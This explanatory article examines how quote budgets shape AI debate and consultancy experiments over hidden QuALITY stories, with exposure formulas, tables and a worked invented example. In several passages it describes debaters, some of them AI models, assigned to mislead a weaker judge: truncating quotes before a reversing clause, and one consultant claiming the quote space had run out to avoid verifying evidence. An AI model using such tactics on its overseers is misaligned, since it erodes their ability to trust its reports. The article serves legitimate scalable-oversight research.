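# Limits on verified quotations in debates about a text the judge cannot read

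## How debates about a hidden passage work, and why quotation is limited

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, debate is a method for getting correct answers out of systems that know more than the person supervising them. Two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks between the answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The hope is that when a debater makes a false claim, the opponent can show that it is false.

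In their first experiment, two agents argued over an image of a handwritten digit before a judge that saw only a few of the pixels. The judge was a classifier (a program that sorts images), and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. Many later experiments replaced the image with a long story and the pixels with quotations. The debaters have read the story, which is the hidden passage, but the judge learns about it only from their arguments and the extracts they quote. Experimenters usually cap those extracts with a quote budget, the maximum amount of checked quotation allowed per turn, per debater or per debate.

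In the main experiment of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people fill every role. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and states how likely each one seems. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters take turns, and the judge can ask questions, until the judge ends the debate and gives a final probability. The debater assigned to defend the correct answer is called the honest side, and the one assigned to defend the wrong answer is called the dishonest side. These names describe only the assignment. An honest-side debater can misread the story, and in at least one of these debates the honest side lied on purpose because that seemed the better tactic.

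In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used large language models (LLMs) as the debaters. Each debate lasts three rounds, and both models write at the same time in each round. A human or model judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

### Why the judge does not get the story

The judge's lack of access to the text stands in for a lack of expertise. Nobody can yet run a controlled test in which people supervise a system that knows things no person knows, because nobody could mark the answers. With a hidden story, the experimenters know the right answer and the debaters can find it, but the judge cannot. Fiction suits this purpose because general knowledge doesn't help the judge guess what happens in it. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%.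 Long stories are also practical, Julian Michael said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, because they supply many repeatable tests of this kind, which are hard to devise.

Hiding the text also forces the judge to use the debate. Khan and colleagues tested debate without hidden information, using GPT-4 as both debaters and the judge. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, debate did worse than asking the model directly. They also found no gain when GPT-4 argued before a weaker judge, Claude 2, and they argue that a judge who can work on the problem unaided can disregard the transcript. The same problem seems to arise when the text is only partly hidden. Michael and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and others in which judges had 90 seconds with the story and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael's team suspects that those judges learned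 more from skimming than from the debaters' snippets.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that access to a text is only one of the ways in which a future system may exceed its supervisor, since it may also reason better or know more mathematics. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes simulating that wider gap as the core difficulty in designing such studies. Some experimenters have therefore dropped the hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters are two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges are either people without expertise in the subject or other models, mostly weaker ones. Other studies, such as *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), still use a hidden passage.

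Debaters can quote everything they know about the story except what they infer from it. Real expertise is different, because much of an expert's practised intuition, or of what a language model has absorbed in training, is not text that can be copied out. A limit on quotation therefore controls fairly directly how much of their advantage the debaters can hand over, but only in this kind of experiment.

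### The QuALITY dataset

Nearly all of these stories come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 texts, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles. The texts average 5,159 tokens (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The question writers read each text in full and wrote four options per question. One of the easier questions is what a character called Russell fears most, and the options are disappointment, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever.

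To find out which questions require more than skimming, Pang and colleagues gave each question to five people who had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another 5 seconds to answer. Other people read the whole text without a time limit. Questions that most of the timed readers got wrong went into the HARD subset, which makes up about half of the dataset. People with unlimited time answer 89.1% of these questions correctly. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues draw on this subset, but use only questions about science fiction texts that every untimed reader answered correctly.

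A two-sided debate needs only two of the four answers. The unhurried readers had also identified the most tempting wrong option, called the best distractor, and both teams keep it alongside the correct answer. This gives the dishonest side evidence to cite. Khan and colleagues report that language models assigned a plainly false answer often concede, whereas a long story usually contains lines that seem to favour the distractor.

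The passage is hidden only if the judge has not seen it before. The stories are freely available on the web, and Michael and colleagues warn that a language model acting as judge may have seen them in training.

### Verified quotes

Software checks which quotations the judge can rely on. In the version that Khan and colleagues use, a debater puts each quotation between tags. The program removes punctuation from the quotation and the story, converts both to lower case and looks for an exact match. It labels the quotation as verified if it finds a match and as unverified if it doesn't. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations.

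Without the check, the dishonest side could invent a story in which its answer is true, and a judge who cannot read the text could not tell it from the real one. But the check confirms only the wording of a quotation. A debater can still stop a quotation just before the clause that reverses its meaning, or present a character's lie as fact. Because the program ignores punctuation, a question quoted without its question mark would also pass. The opponent can respond by quoting the rest of the sentence, but that uses up part of the opponent's own budget.

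### Consultancy

A judge's accuracy means little without a baseline. The usual one is consultancy, in which an expert who has read the story argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions, with no opponent. The expert argues for the correct answer half the time, and the judge does not know which half. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of a common training method, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to produce outputs that sound true, whether or not they are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure in ordinary use, where a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

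Human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people, even though the consultants showed their judges more of the story than the debaters did. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had every reason to quote that evidence. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. Beating consultancy therefore doesn't show how much the judge learned from the arguments and how much from the quotations.

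### Too much evidence, or too little

A quote budget can fail in two opposite ways, and an invented story illustrates both. Five people work at a remote weather station. When a relief ship comes to take them home, Mara, the cook, stays behind. The debate question is why she stayed. The correct answer is that she gave up her place to a child who had been hiding at the station. The distractor is that she feared punishment for breaking the radio. Each debater may quote up to 100 characters in the whole debate, counting spaces and punctuation.

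Suppose that on the last page Mara writes to her sister, "I stayed so the boy could have my berth." If the honest side quotes this 40-character line, the result is evidence leakage, which means the judge can answer correctly from the verified quotes alone, without reading any of the arguments.

Now delete the letter, and let readers work out the answer from three sentences many pages apart:

- "The ship had five berths, and the captain would not carry a sixth."
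- "Five of them worked at the station, yet six cups stood in the sink."
- "From the hill Mara counted five passengers, one of them very small."

Together the sentences make the honest side's case, but quoting them all takes 200 characters. Any two take more than 130, so the honest side can show only one, which the dishonest side can explain away. The dishonest side's best evidence, "If they find out who broke the radio, I am finished", fits easily at about 50 characters. The honest debater can describe the missing sentences in prose, but the judge has no reason to believe a description over a verified quote. This is starvation, meaning that the budget is too small for the honest side to show the evidence its answer depends on.

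The two versions had the same limit and differed in only one line of the story. Whether 100 characters is too much or too little depends on how the evidence is spread through the text, which varies from question to question. In an experiment that applies one limit to hundreds of questions, quotations can give away the answer to some questions and provide too little evidence on others. The first problem raises the judge's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the arguing and the second lowers it, so an unremarkable average may hide both.

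A supervisor who only wants the right answer might be happy with leakage, since the honest debater found the decisive line among thousands of words. But leakage is a problem for an experimenter who wants to know whether argument helps. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a hidden text to quote from, but that the advantage was small or absent on tasks without one. This may mean that judges in hidden-passage debates gain mostly from the text they get to see.

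A smaller budget would have prevented the leak in Mara's story only if it were below 40 characters, which is too few to quote much of anything. Choosing different questions works better. Michael and colleagues left out questions that the QuALITY readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context, so that a single quote could not easily settle the debate. By the readers' ratings, these questions make up about 19% of the HARD subset. The filter is rough because readers agreed poorly about how much context a question needs (a median score of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and because they were rating questions with four options. When only two options are left, a sentence that only rules out the distractor is enough to settle the debate.

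Judges who see too little of the text need a larger quotation budget, but Michael and colleagues note that if debates could go on forever, the debaters could reveal the entire story and close the gap in knowledge between them and the judge. Bowman (2023) points out in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that in very long debates on QuALITY, the judge can read the story and ignore the debaters. The New York University team therefore capped quotation at 250 characters per debater's turn and slightly reduced the judge's score for every extra round. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, set no limit, yet found that the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant while the debating model trained. He would have added a penalty or a stricter rule if the amount had risen sharply or the model had tried to quote the whole passage.

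## Choosing what to limit and calculating how much the judge can see

The same number of characters can be a strict limit or a loose one, depending on whether it applies to each turn, each debater, or the whole debate. Suppose the full story about Mara is 30,000 characters long, or about 6,000 words, and two debaters argue over it for three rounds. The experimenter wants the judge to see at most 1,200 characters of it. To set that limit, the experimenter could allow each debater 200 characters per turn, give each debater 600 characters to use at any point, or let both debaters share a pool of 1,200.

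### Characters, words, tokens or number of quotes

Characters are the easiest unit to enforce because a program can count them without defining a word, and a person can watch a counter while typing. Language models receive their limit as an instruction, usually as a number of words. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as a debater, they divided their character limit by five to get a word limit, which is slightly generous because it ignores the spaces between words. Switching units can also cause mistakes. Their published prompt gives the quote limit twice, once correctly converted to 50 words and once as 250 words instead of 250 characters. The error probably made little difference, since GPT-4 used only about a quarter of its allowance.

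Tokens are the natural unit for a language model, but different models split text into tokens differently, so the same token limit can allow more or less text when the experimenter changes models. In the stories that Michael and colleagues used, one tokenizer (the program that splits the text) averaged 4.4 characters per token.

A cap on the number of quotes stops a debater from splicing together many fragments, but it doesn't limit the total length quoted unless each quote also has a maximum length. Khan and colleagues found that Claude models used more quotes than the other models they tested, but shorter ones, while stronger debaters tended to prefer long quotes. A cap on the number of quotes would therefore favour debaters who use a few long quotes, while a cap on characters would favour those who use many short ones.

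The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a quotation. Kenton and colleagues tell their judge to treat text in ordinary quotation marks as unverified, because the program checks only what a debater has tagged. A budget that covers only verified quotes would not count this text. The judge should ignore it, but Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite being told not to. A stricter program could search each turn for long runs of words that match the story and count those toward the budget too.

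### Per turn, per debater or per debate

Exposure is the share of the hidden passage that the judge has seen in distinct verified quotes by the end. With a per-turn budget, its upper limit is:

Maximum exposure = rounds × debaters × quote budget per turn ÷ passage length

With a limit per debater per round, the judge can see at most 3 × 2 × 200 ÷ 30,000, or 4%, of Mara's story. If each debater has one budget for the whole debate, the maximum doesn't depend on the number of rounds (2 × 600 ÷ 30,000). If the debaters share one budget, it doesn't depend on the number of debaters either (1,200 ÷ 30,000). With these limits, the three rules give the same maximum only when the debate lasts three rounds.

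| Quote budget | Most the judge can see after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | Most that one side can quote in 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 characters per turn | 400 (1.3%) | 1,200 (4%) | 2,400 (8%) | 600 |
| 600 characters per debater | 1,200 (4%) | 1,200 (4%) | 1,200 (4%) | 600 |
| 1,200 characters shared | 1,200 (4%) | 1,200 (4%) | 1,200 (4%) | 1,200 |

Even in a three-round debate, a limit of 200 quoted characters per turn has different effects from a limit of 600 in total. Suppose the honest side's best evidence is a 450-character conversation between Mara and the captain. Under the per-turn limit, the honest side needs all three turns to quote it, and the judge reads the end too late for anyone to discuss it. Under the total limit, the honest side can quote the whole conversation in its opening statement, but then has only 150 characters left to quote in answer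 to the other side's evidence.

A per-turn budget therefore suits evidence that comes in short pieces, and it guarantees both sides room to quote in reply. However, it breaks up long passages, and unused characters do not carry over, so debaters have a reason to quote something in every turn, whether or not it helps the judge.

The shared pool sets exactly how much quoted text the judge can see, but it gives an advantage to whoever quotes first. The dishonest debater could use 800 characters on the weather around the station, leaving the honest debater too few to quote the conversation with the captain. If both debaters write at the same time, they can also exceed the pool, so the experimenter needs a rule for whose quotes to cut. Giving each debater a separate limit avoids both problems.

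In consultancy, the formula has one speaker instead of two. A consultant in the Mara experiment would need a limit of 400 characters per turn to give the judge the same maximum per round. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both double their limits for consultants for this reason.

### A separate quote budget or only an argument limit

An argument limit caps the length of a whole turn, including quotations. Michael and colleagues set an argument limit and a smaller quote budget within it, while Khan and colleagues set only an argument limit. Suppose Mara's debaters may write 900 characters per turn. Without a quote budget, they could fill every turn with quotations, which would raise the maximum exposure from 4% to 18% (3 × 2 × 900 ÷ 30,000).

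A single limit lets debaters decide how much evidence a question needs, and every quotation leaves them less space for explanation. But the experimenter no longer controls how much of the text the judge sees, and that amount may drift. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate over QuALITY stories and found that its speeches contained 96% more quoted words by the end of training than at the start. Judges also became more accurate during the same training. Without a fixed amount of quotation, it is hard to know how much of such an improvement comes from better arguing and how much from extra text.

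A debate with a language-model judge needs a limit on argument length even if it has a quote budget. Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words and found that GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, favoured the longer arguments.

The quote limit also has to be lower than the argument limit. Quoted words count towards the argument limit, so an equal quote limit adds no restriction. A debate prompt in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) sets both at 100 words, and the experimenters did not enforce either one. Debaters do not reliably keep to a limit that is only stated in the prompt. Khan and colleagues report that Claude sometimes overshot its target by 70 words, so they discarded arguments outside a set range and, when too few remained, cut the long ones short. If a cut falls in the middle of a quotation, their program closes the quotation and checks the remaining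 fragment, so the judge may see a verified quote that ends earlier than the debater intended.

### Repeated and extended quotes

Repeating a quote doesn't show the judge any more of the story, but it can be useful. If the dishonest side misdescribes a line quoted in the first round, the honest side may want to repeat the exact words in its correction. Counting repeats against the quote budget discourages padding, but it also means such corrections leave less room for new quotes. If repeats don't count, the argument limit still stops debaters from filling the debate with old material.

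Instructions against repetition have had limited success. Khan and colleagues told their debaters that repeating quotes brings no advantage, but in debates that human judges got wrong, they often found the honest side reusing old quotes instead of presenting new evidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 had similar instructions, yet 35% of the material it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for people. Training can make this worse. In the second speech of the consultant that Arnesen and colleagues trained, 98% of the quoted material came from its first speech. An experimenter who counted all quotations would overstate how much evidence that consultant presented.

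Judges sometimes want to see what comes just before or after a quote. Extending the quote can expose a misleading cut and gives the judge some control over which parts of the story to see. After their feedback sessions, Michael and colleagues passed on the advice that judges of consultancies should ask to see more of the text around specific quotes, or even randomly chosen parts of the story that the consultant has avoided.

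If the judge's requests for longer quotations count against the debater's own budget, they can use up characters that side needed for something else, and a request may not fit. In one debate that Michael and colleagues published, the judge twice asked the dishonest side for a whole exchange. The debater eventually replied that the exchange was over the limit and quoted as much as would fit. A small separate allowance solves this. If Mara's judge can request 100 extra characters after each of the first two rounds, the maximum share of the text the judge can see rises from 4% to 4.7%.

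It is uncertain whether letting the judge request more text is worth the complication. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate with and without the chance to question the debaters. But they tested questions in general, and a request for more text gets verified evidence, while an ordinary question may get only another claim.

### A fixed number of rounds or a judge who stops

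With a fixed number of rounds, the experimenter knows in advance the most text the judge can see and can make that maximum equal across conditions. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds partly because this lets a debater criticise the opponent in the second round and defend itself in the third.

Letting the judge end the debate is closer to how a busy supervisor would work. Michael and colleagues also argue that it keeps debaters honest, since a debater who lies can never be sure that the opponent won't get another turn. But a per-turn budget then sets no fixed maximum on how much of the text the judge can see. Judges had also stopped after a single round in 25% of the human debates that ended with a wrong judgment. In Mara's debate, a judge who did that would have seen at most 400 characters under the per-turn rule.

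A budget for each debater limits the total to 1,200 characters however long the judge continues. But because any round might be the last, debaters have good reason to use most of their budget in the first round rather than save characters they may never get to use. A minimum of two rounds would weaken this incentive a little.

Stopping rules also complicate comparisons between debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues matched the amount of quotation per round, but their human consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds and their human debates 2.7, so the total amount of quotation still differed.

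### Calculating actual exposure and utilisation

Debaters rarely use everything they have, so the maximum needs to be compared with what the judge saw:

Actual exposure = distinct quoted characters ÷ passage length

To count distinct characters, a program can mark every position in the story that a verified quote covers, then count the marked positions. A quote of characters 1,001 to 1,200 and another of characters 1,101 to 1,300 total 400 characters but reveal only 300 distinct ones. If a short phrase occurs several times in the story, the program also has to record which occurrence the debater quoted.

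Utilisation is the share of the quote budget that debaters spend on new quotations:

Utilisation = new quoted characters ÷ characters allowed

Suppose that after three rounds under the per-turn rule, Mara's honest side has quoted 540 characters, all of them new. The dishonest side has quoted 420, of which 120 had already appeared. The judge has seen 840 distinct characters, so actual exposure is 2.8% and utilisation is 70% (840 ÷ 1,200). The honest side used 90% of its budget for new material and the dishonest side used 50%. The per-side figures are worth calculating too, because the combined figure doesn't show that the honest side had almost no budget left.

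Actual exposure equals utilisation times maximum exposure over the same rounds (here 70% of 4%). In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, debaters quoted on average 362 new characters per round out of a possible 500, a utilisation of 72%. With an average of 2.7 rounds per debate and 27,700 characters per story, that gives an exposure of 3.5%, which matches the figure they report.

When a judge stops a debate early, the total characters allowed under a per-turn budget should count only the rounds that took place. Under a per-debater budget, the whole allowance is available from the start, so an early end produces low utilisation even if the debaters were saving characters for later. Utilisation percentages under the two budgets are therefore not directly comparable.

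### Why length is a poor measure of information

Exposure measures how much text the judge saw, which is different from how much the judge learned. Michael and colleagues measure learning in bits, using the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer:

Information gained = log₂(final probability ÷ initial probability)

A judge who starts at 50% and ends certain of the correct answer has gained log₂(1 ÷ 0.5), or one bit, which is all there is to learn about a choice between two answers. Mara's line to her sister can supply that bit in 40 characters, about 0.13% of the story. Two thousand characters about ice and wind would expose fifty times as much text and could still leave the judge at 50%.

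Real debates show a similar mismatch. Human consultants revealed more new text per round than human debaters (402 characters against 362), but their judges gained an average of 0.01 bits per round, compared with 0.09 in debate. A judge who moves towards the wrong answer has a negative gain, so the low average for consultancy partly reflects dishonest consultants cancelling out gains from honest ones. The gains also come from the arguments, not just the quotes. Still, the amount of quoted text did not determine how much judges learned.

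As with Mara's letter, a smaller budget would not help, because a name may be enough to answer a question about who stole something. Quotations might leak evidence, which is also a problem for the claim in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* that hiding the text makes the judge decide solely on the quality of the arguments.

A character limit does control how much effort the judge spends reading. At an ordinary reading speed, 1,200 characters take about a minute and Mara's full story takes about 25 minutes. The limit stops the judge from answering by reading most of the story, which matters if debate is eventually to work with more evidence than any judge could read. It also restricts how many separate pieces of evidence each side can show and how much context can come with them. But two debates with the same 4% exposure are equal only in the amount the judge reads, since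 Mara's letter may be quoted in just one of them.

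## The limit chosen in the New York University study with human debaters

Two earlier experiments let the judge look at the story for a short time. For one of them, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. An argument could be up to 500 characters long, and the writer attached one to three extracts from the story, each of up to 250 characters. The extracts did not count towards the 500 characters, so each side could show the judge up to 750 characters of the story, or 1,500 between them. The researchers chose these limits to keep the writing concise and to make sure judges could read everything in time.

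Judges had 90 seconds and could scroll through the whole story. With the story alone, they answered between 62.5% and 70.2% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. When they also had the extracts, they answered 72.3% to 74.0% correctly. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further (67.7% to 71.7%). Judges who reported reading the extracts did significantly better than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

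The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a written reply to each argument. Writers could attach more extracts to their replies, and the paper gives no limit on these. Judges had five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the extracts, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and replies. When the payments gave them more reason to abstain if unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

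A judge who can skim has less use for quotes. At an ordinary reading speed, a judge can read about 360 words in 90 seconds, or 7% of a 5,000-word story, and about 24% in five minutes. Judges also had to read the debaters' material in that time, but they could search the story for a name or phrase. The 250-character limit on extracts hardly restricted them, because clicking on an extract took them to its place in the story, where they could keep reading. The extracts may have helped mainly by showing judges where to look.

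### 250 quoted characters in a turn of 750

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judge and removed the time limit. A debater's turn could be up to 750 characters long, and up to 250 of those could be verified quotes. A debater who used all 250 therefore had 500 characters left for argument, the same as in the one-turn study. Both limits were doubled for a consultant, to 1,500 characters per turn and 500 for quotes.

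Both formats allowed 500 characters of verified quotation per round. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so one round could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story (500 ÷ 27,700).

Doubling the consultant's budget gives the two formats the same total, but they still differ. A consultant can quote an unbroken passage of 500 characters in one turn, while a debater has to stop at 250 and continue in the next round. The 500 characters in a debate also come from two people who want the judge to see different things, whereas those in a consultancy all come from one person, although the judge can ask for particular passages, such as one from the beginning of the story and one from the end.

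The researchers chose the limits through pilot experiments that began in autumn 2022, first taking part themselves and then recruiting members of the university's debate team. They settled on 750 and 250 characters because debaters did not always use all of a longer limit, and shorter limits sometimes made it hard to write a coherent and complete argument. They add that other kinds of questions may need different limits.

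These reasons are sensible, but they concern how comfortably debaters could write, not how much judges learned. The paper doesn't report which other lengths the team tried or how accurate judges were with each. It also gives the same explanation for the turn length and the quotation limit. Debaters could have difficulty writing a complete argument because the turn is short, the quotation limit is low or both, so the pilots don't show what would have happened with 750-character turns and only 150 characters of quotation.

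The limit of 250 characters per turn seems to have been workable for these stories and questions. The researchers had already removed questions that a single quote seemed likely to settle. Anyone who wants to use the same limit for legal contracts or scientific papers would need to run their own pilot. A contract clause can easily exceed 250 characters, and cutting it short may remove an important exception.

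### How much of the budget debaters used

The study had four conditions, with either people or GPT-4 as the experts in either debate or consultancy. The judges were always people. The quotation figures below count only new material, and those for debate are totals for both debaters.

| Condition | Sessions | Average rounds | New quotation per round (of 500 characters) | Utilisation | Quotation that was repeated | Exposure | Judge accuracy |
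|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 362 | 72% | 3% | 3.5% | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 402 | 80% | 2% | 5.8% | 74% |
| AI debate | 87 | 3.8 | 127 | 25% | 35% | 1.7% | 78% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 169 | 34% | 26% | 2.6% | 80% |

The calculation that gave 3.5% exposure for human debate also reproduces the 5.8% that Michael and colleagues report for human consultancy (402 × 4.0 ÷ 27,700), and it gives the two AI figures. Multiplying averages is only approximate, because long sessions may contain more or less quotation per round than short ones. If everyone had used the whole budget in the same number of rounds, exposure would have been 4.9% in human debate and 7.2% in human consultancy.

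Human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters, even though they wrote less. New quotes made up about 40% of what a consultant wrote (402 of 1,004 characters per round) and about 27% of what a debater wrote (362 of 1,319). The researchers suggest that a consultant has to rely on evidence because the judge has no reason to trust anything else. In debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent fails to refute it, so a debater needs fewer quotes.

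Repetition explains only part of GPT-4's low utilisation. Counting repeated quotes, it still quoted only about 195 characters per round in debates (127 ÷ 0.65), or 39% of the budget. Judges often said it was difficult to get new quotes out of the model. The AI conditions therefore provide little evidence on whether 250 characters is a good limit, since the limit rarely constrained GPT-4.

The limit mattered more to human debaters than their average use of 72% suggests. A debater who quotes 250 characters in one turn and 110 in the next averages only 180, or 72% of the limit, but may have had to leave something out of the first turn. Averages don't show how often that happened. It should be possible to count the turns that reached the limit, since the transcripts are public and New York University's archive also holds a copy of the study's data, titled *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable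 Experts"*.

In one published consultancy, the judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to the Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. The consultant, who was defending the wrong answer, claimed that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the consultant began to quote a sentence about the arrest of two Cuban agents and the discovery of their weapons. The verified part stops just before the mention of the weapons. The consultant typed the rest without verification, said that the quote space had run out and offered to verify it in the next turn, but never did.

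In a debate on the same question, the honest side quoted that sentence in its opening statement. The consultant may have run out of space, because most of the text quoted that turn was a conversation about plastic surgery. But a judge can't easily tell whether an expert has run out of space or is making an excuse, and a dishonest expert can run out deliberately by quoting something else first.

The same consultancy shows why exposure can understate how much of the story a judge reads. The consultant pasted in long stretches of dialogue without marking them as quotes, and the judge eventually banned these "free quotes" and asked to see only verified text, which is highlighted in yellow. The unmarked passages counted only toward the argument limit, so a consultant who had used all 500 characters of verified quotation could still paste in another 1,000 characters of the story, accurately or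 not.

### What another round costs the judge

In the pilots, the researchers tried letting the debaters continue until both agreed to stop. These debates often ended too early because the honest side overestimated how convincing it had been. The main study gave the decision to the judge and charged a small price for each extra round:

Judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

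The logarithm rewards judges for stating their real confidence. A judge who is certain and right scores 0 before the penalty, while one who gives both answers 50% scores −1. A judge who is certain and wrong would score negative infinity. Judges earned an hourly wage, and their points counted only toward a place on a leaderboard.

A judge who knows nothing can guess at 50% straight away and score −1. Being certain of the right answer scores one point more, but each continuation subtracts 0.05, so 20 continuations cancel that gain. A judge who continues 20 times has seen 21 rounds and, even if certain of the right answer by then, scores no better than one who guessed at the start. At 500 quoted characters per round, the judge would see at most 10,500 characters in 21 rounds, or about 38% of an average story. An appendix to the paper defines the penalty by the number of turns taken. Under that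 definition, the first round may also subtract 0.05, which would make the break-even point 20 rounds, or 36%.

This is the most rounds it makes sense to plan in advance, but the judge can continue past it. Stopping doesn't recover points already lost, so after 20 fruitless rounds, a judge who expects the next one to settle the question should still accept losing another 0.05 points for it.

The researchers chose 0.05 by looking at a judge who is already 90% confident. If that confidence is accurate, the judge's expected score before penalties is:

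0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = −0.47

At 92% the expected score is −0.40. The gain of 0.07 is larger than the penalty, so another round is worthwhile even if it only moves the judge from 90% to 92%. An undecided judge needs a much bigger change, because moving from 50% to 60% improves the expected score by only 0.03. That judge has to reach about 63% before the gain matches the penalty. The penalty therefore leaves judges who are nearly sure with a reason to check once more, but discourages further rounds when a judge is learning little.

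Judges stopped sooner than was optimal under the scoring rule. The researchers suspect that the time and effort of judging another round, which they hadn't taken into account, also discouraged judges from continuing. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, far fewer than 21, so the judges' limited patience probably did more than the point penalty to keep exposure low. With busier judges or harder stories, the same penalty could produce quite different totals.

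The two sessions about *The Cool War* show how much the length could vary. The debate lasted three rounds, and the judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer. The consultancy lasted eleven rounds, and the judge finished 60% sure of the wrong answer, despite asking for the first and last 500 characters of the story. The debaters could have shown at most 1,500 characters of verified text, and the consultant 5,500. If the length penalty counts only continuations, the scores are about −0.11 for the debate and −1.82 for the consultancy. The researchers selected these transcripts because they were interesting, so the two sessions illustrate the difference between the formats but don't measure it.

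Human debate was the only condition in which judges scored better on average than they would have by answering 50% and stopping immediately. They averaged −0.89, compared with −1.24 in human consultancy, −1.20 in AI debate and −1.16 in AI consultancy. In those three conditions, what the average judge learned did not make up for the penalty for the rounds used.

### Whether quotation explains the advantage of debate

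Judges saw about 977 characters of new quotation in a human debate and about 1,608 in a human consultancy, so debaters provided only 61% as much evidence as consultants. Judges were still ten points more accurate in debates, and a larger amount of verified quotation can't explain that advantage.

If the consultancies had stopped after 2.7 rounds, with the same amount quoted per round, judges would have seen about 1,085 characters, or 3.9% of the story, which is still slightly more than in debate.

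However, the consultants' quotes may have been less useful, since in half of the sessions the person choosing them was trying to hide the truth, as happened with Pashkov and the Cubans. Debate might help because the two sides argue well, or because a second person with access to the story shows the judge the right quotes. The totals fit either explanation. An experimenter would have to show judges the quotes without the arguments to find out which is correct.

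Judges chose when to stop, and a judge who was still unsure had a reason to ask for another round. Difficult sessions would then be longer and contain more quotation, even if the additional quotes helped. Uncertainty in consultancy probably caused some of the gap between 3.5% and 5.8%, so the gap also doesn't show that judges do better when they see less. A fixed number of rounds would remove this problem.

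The results from the AI conditions don't suggest that accuracy simply rises with the amount of text revealed. Human consultancy revealed the most text and had the lowest accuracy, while AI consultancy revealed less than half as much and had an accuracy of 80%. But GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of those where it argued for the correct one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges may therefore have done well with GPT-4 more because they could easily tell when it was defending a wrong answer than because of what they learned from its quotes.

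A more serious concern is that the difference of ten percentage points between human debate and human consultancy may be due to chance. It comes from 250 sessions and has a p-value of 0.04, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the formats were equally good. A rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from almost zero to about 20 points.

The researchers also did not assign sessions to the conditions completely at random. They collected data from February to August 2023, but did not develop the consultancy condition until June or add the AI debaters until July. Some participants left and others joined in that time. Judges also had more practice with human debates than with consultancies, which could have made debate look better. The consultants had been debating for months by then and may have become better at misleading judges, which would have the same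 effect.

Michael and colleagues tried to correct for part of this with a statistical model that allows some judges to be better than others. In this model, a typical judge's accuracy is about 86% in human debate and 75% in human consultancy, and the difference is still just significant (p = 0.0487). They also found no clear sign that the choice of stories or questions determined the results. These checks make it less likely that a few good judges produced the whole difference, but they don't correct for the skill of the debaters or for practice over time.

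The result also comes from a single kind of task, as Michael acknowledges in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Within that task, it is good evidence that debaters didn't win by flooding the judge with text, but much weaker evidence for setting the quote limit at 250, because the main study never varied it.

A different quote limit might have improved judges' accuracy, but not by much. Some QuALITY answers are debatable or wrong, and the researchers used the debaters' ratings of the answers to estimate that even an excellent judge would agree with the official answer only about 92.5% of the time. Judges of human debates were already within 8.5 points of that. If the estimate is right, a higher limit could have added at most those 8.5 points, and only by correcting mistakes judges made because they had seen too little of the story.

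## Limits used when language models debate

Of the five studies compared here, only the New York University study sets a separate limit on quotations. All the debaters in the other four are language models. Three of those four limit the length of the whole turn and let the debater decide how much of it to use for quotations. The fourth does not limit quotation.

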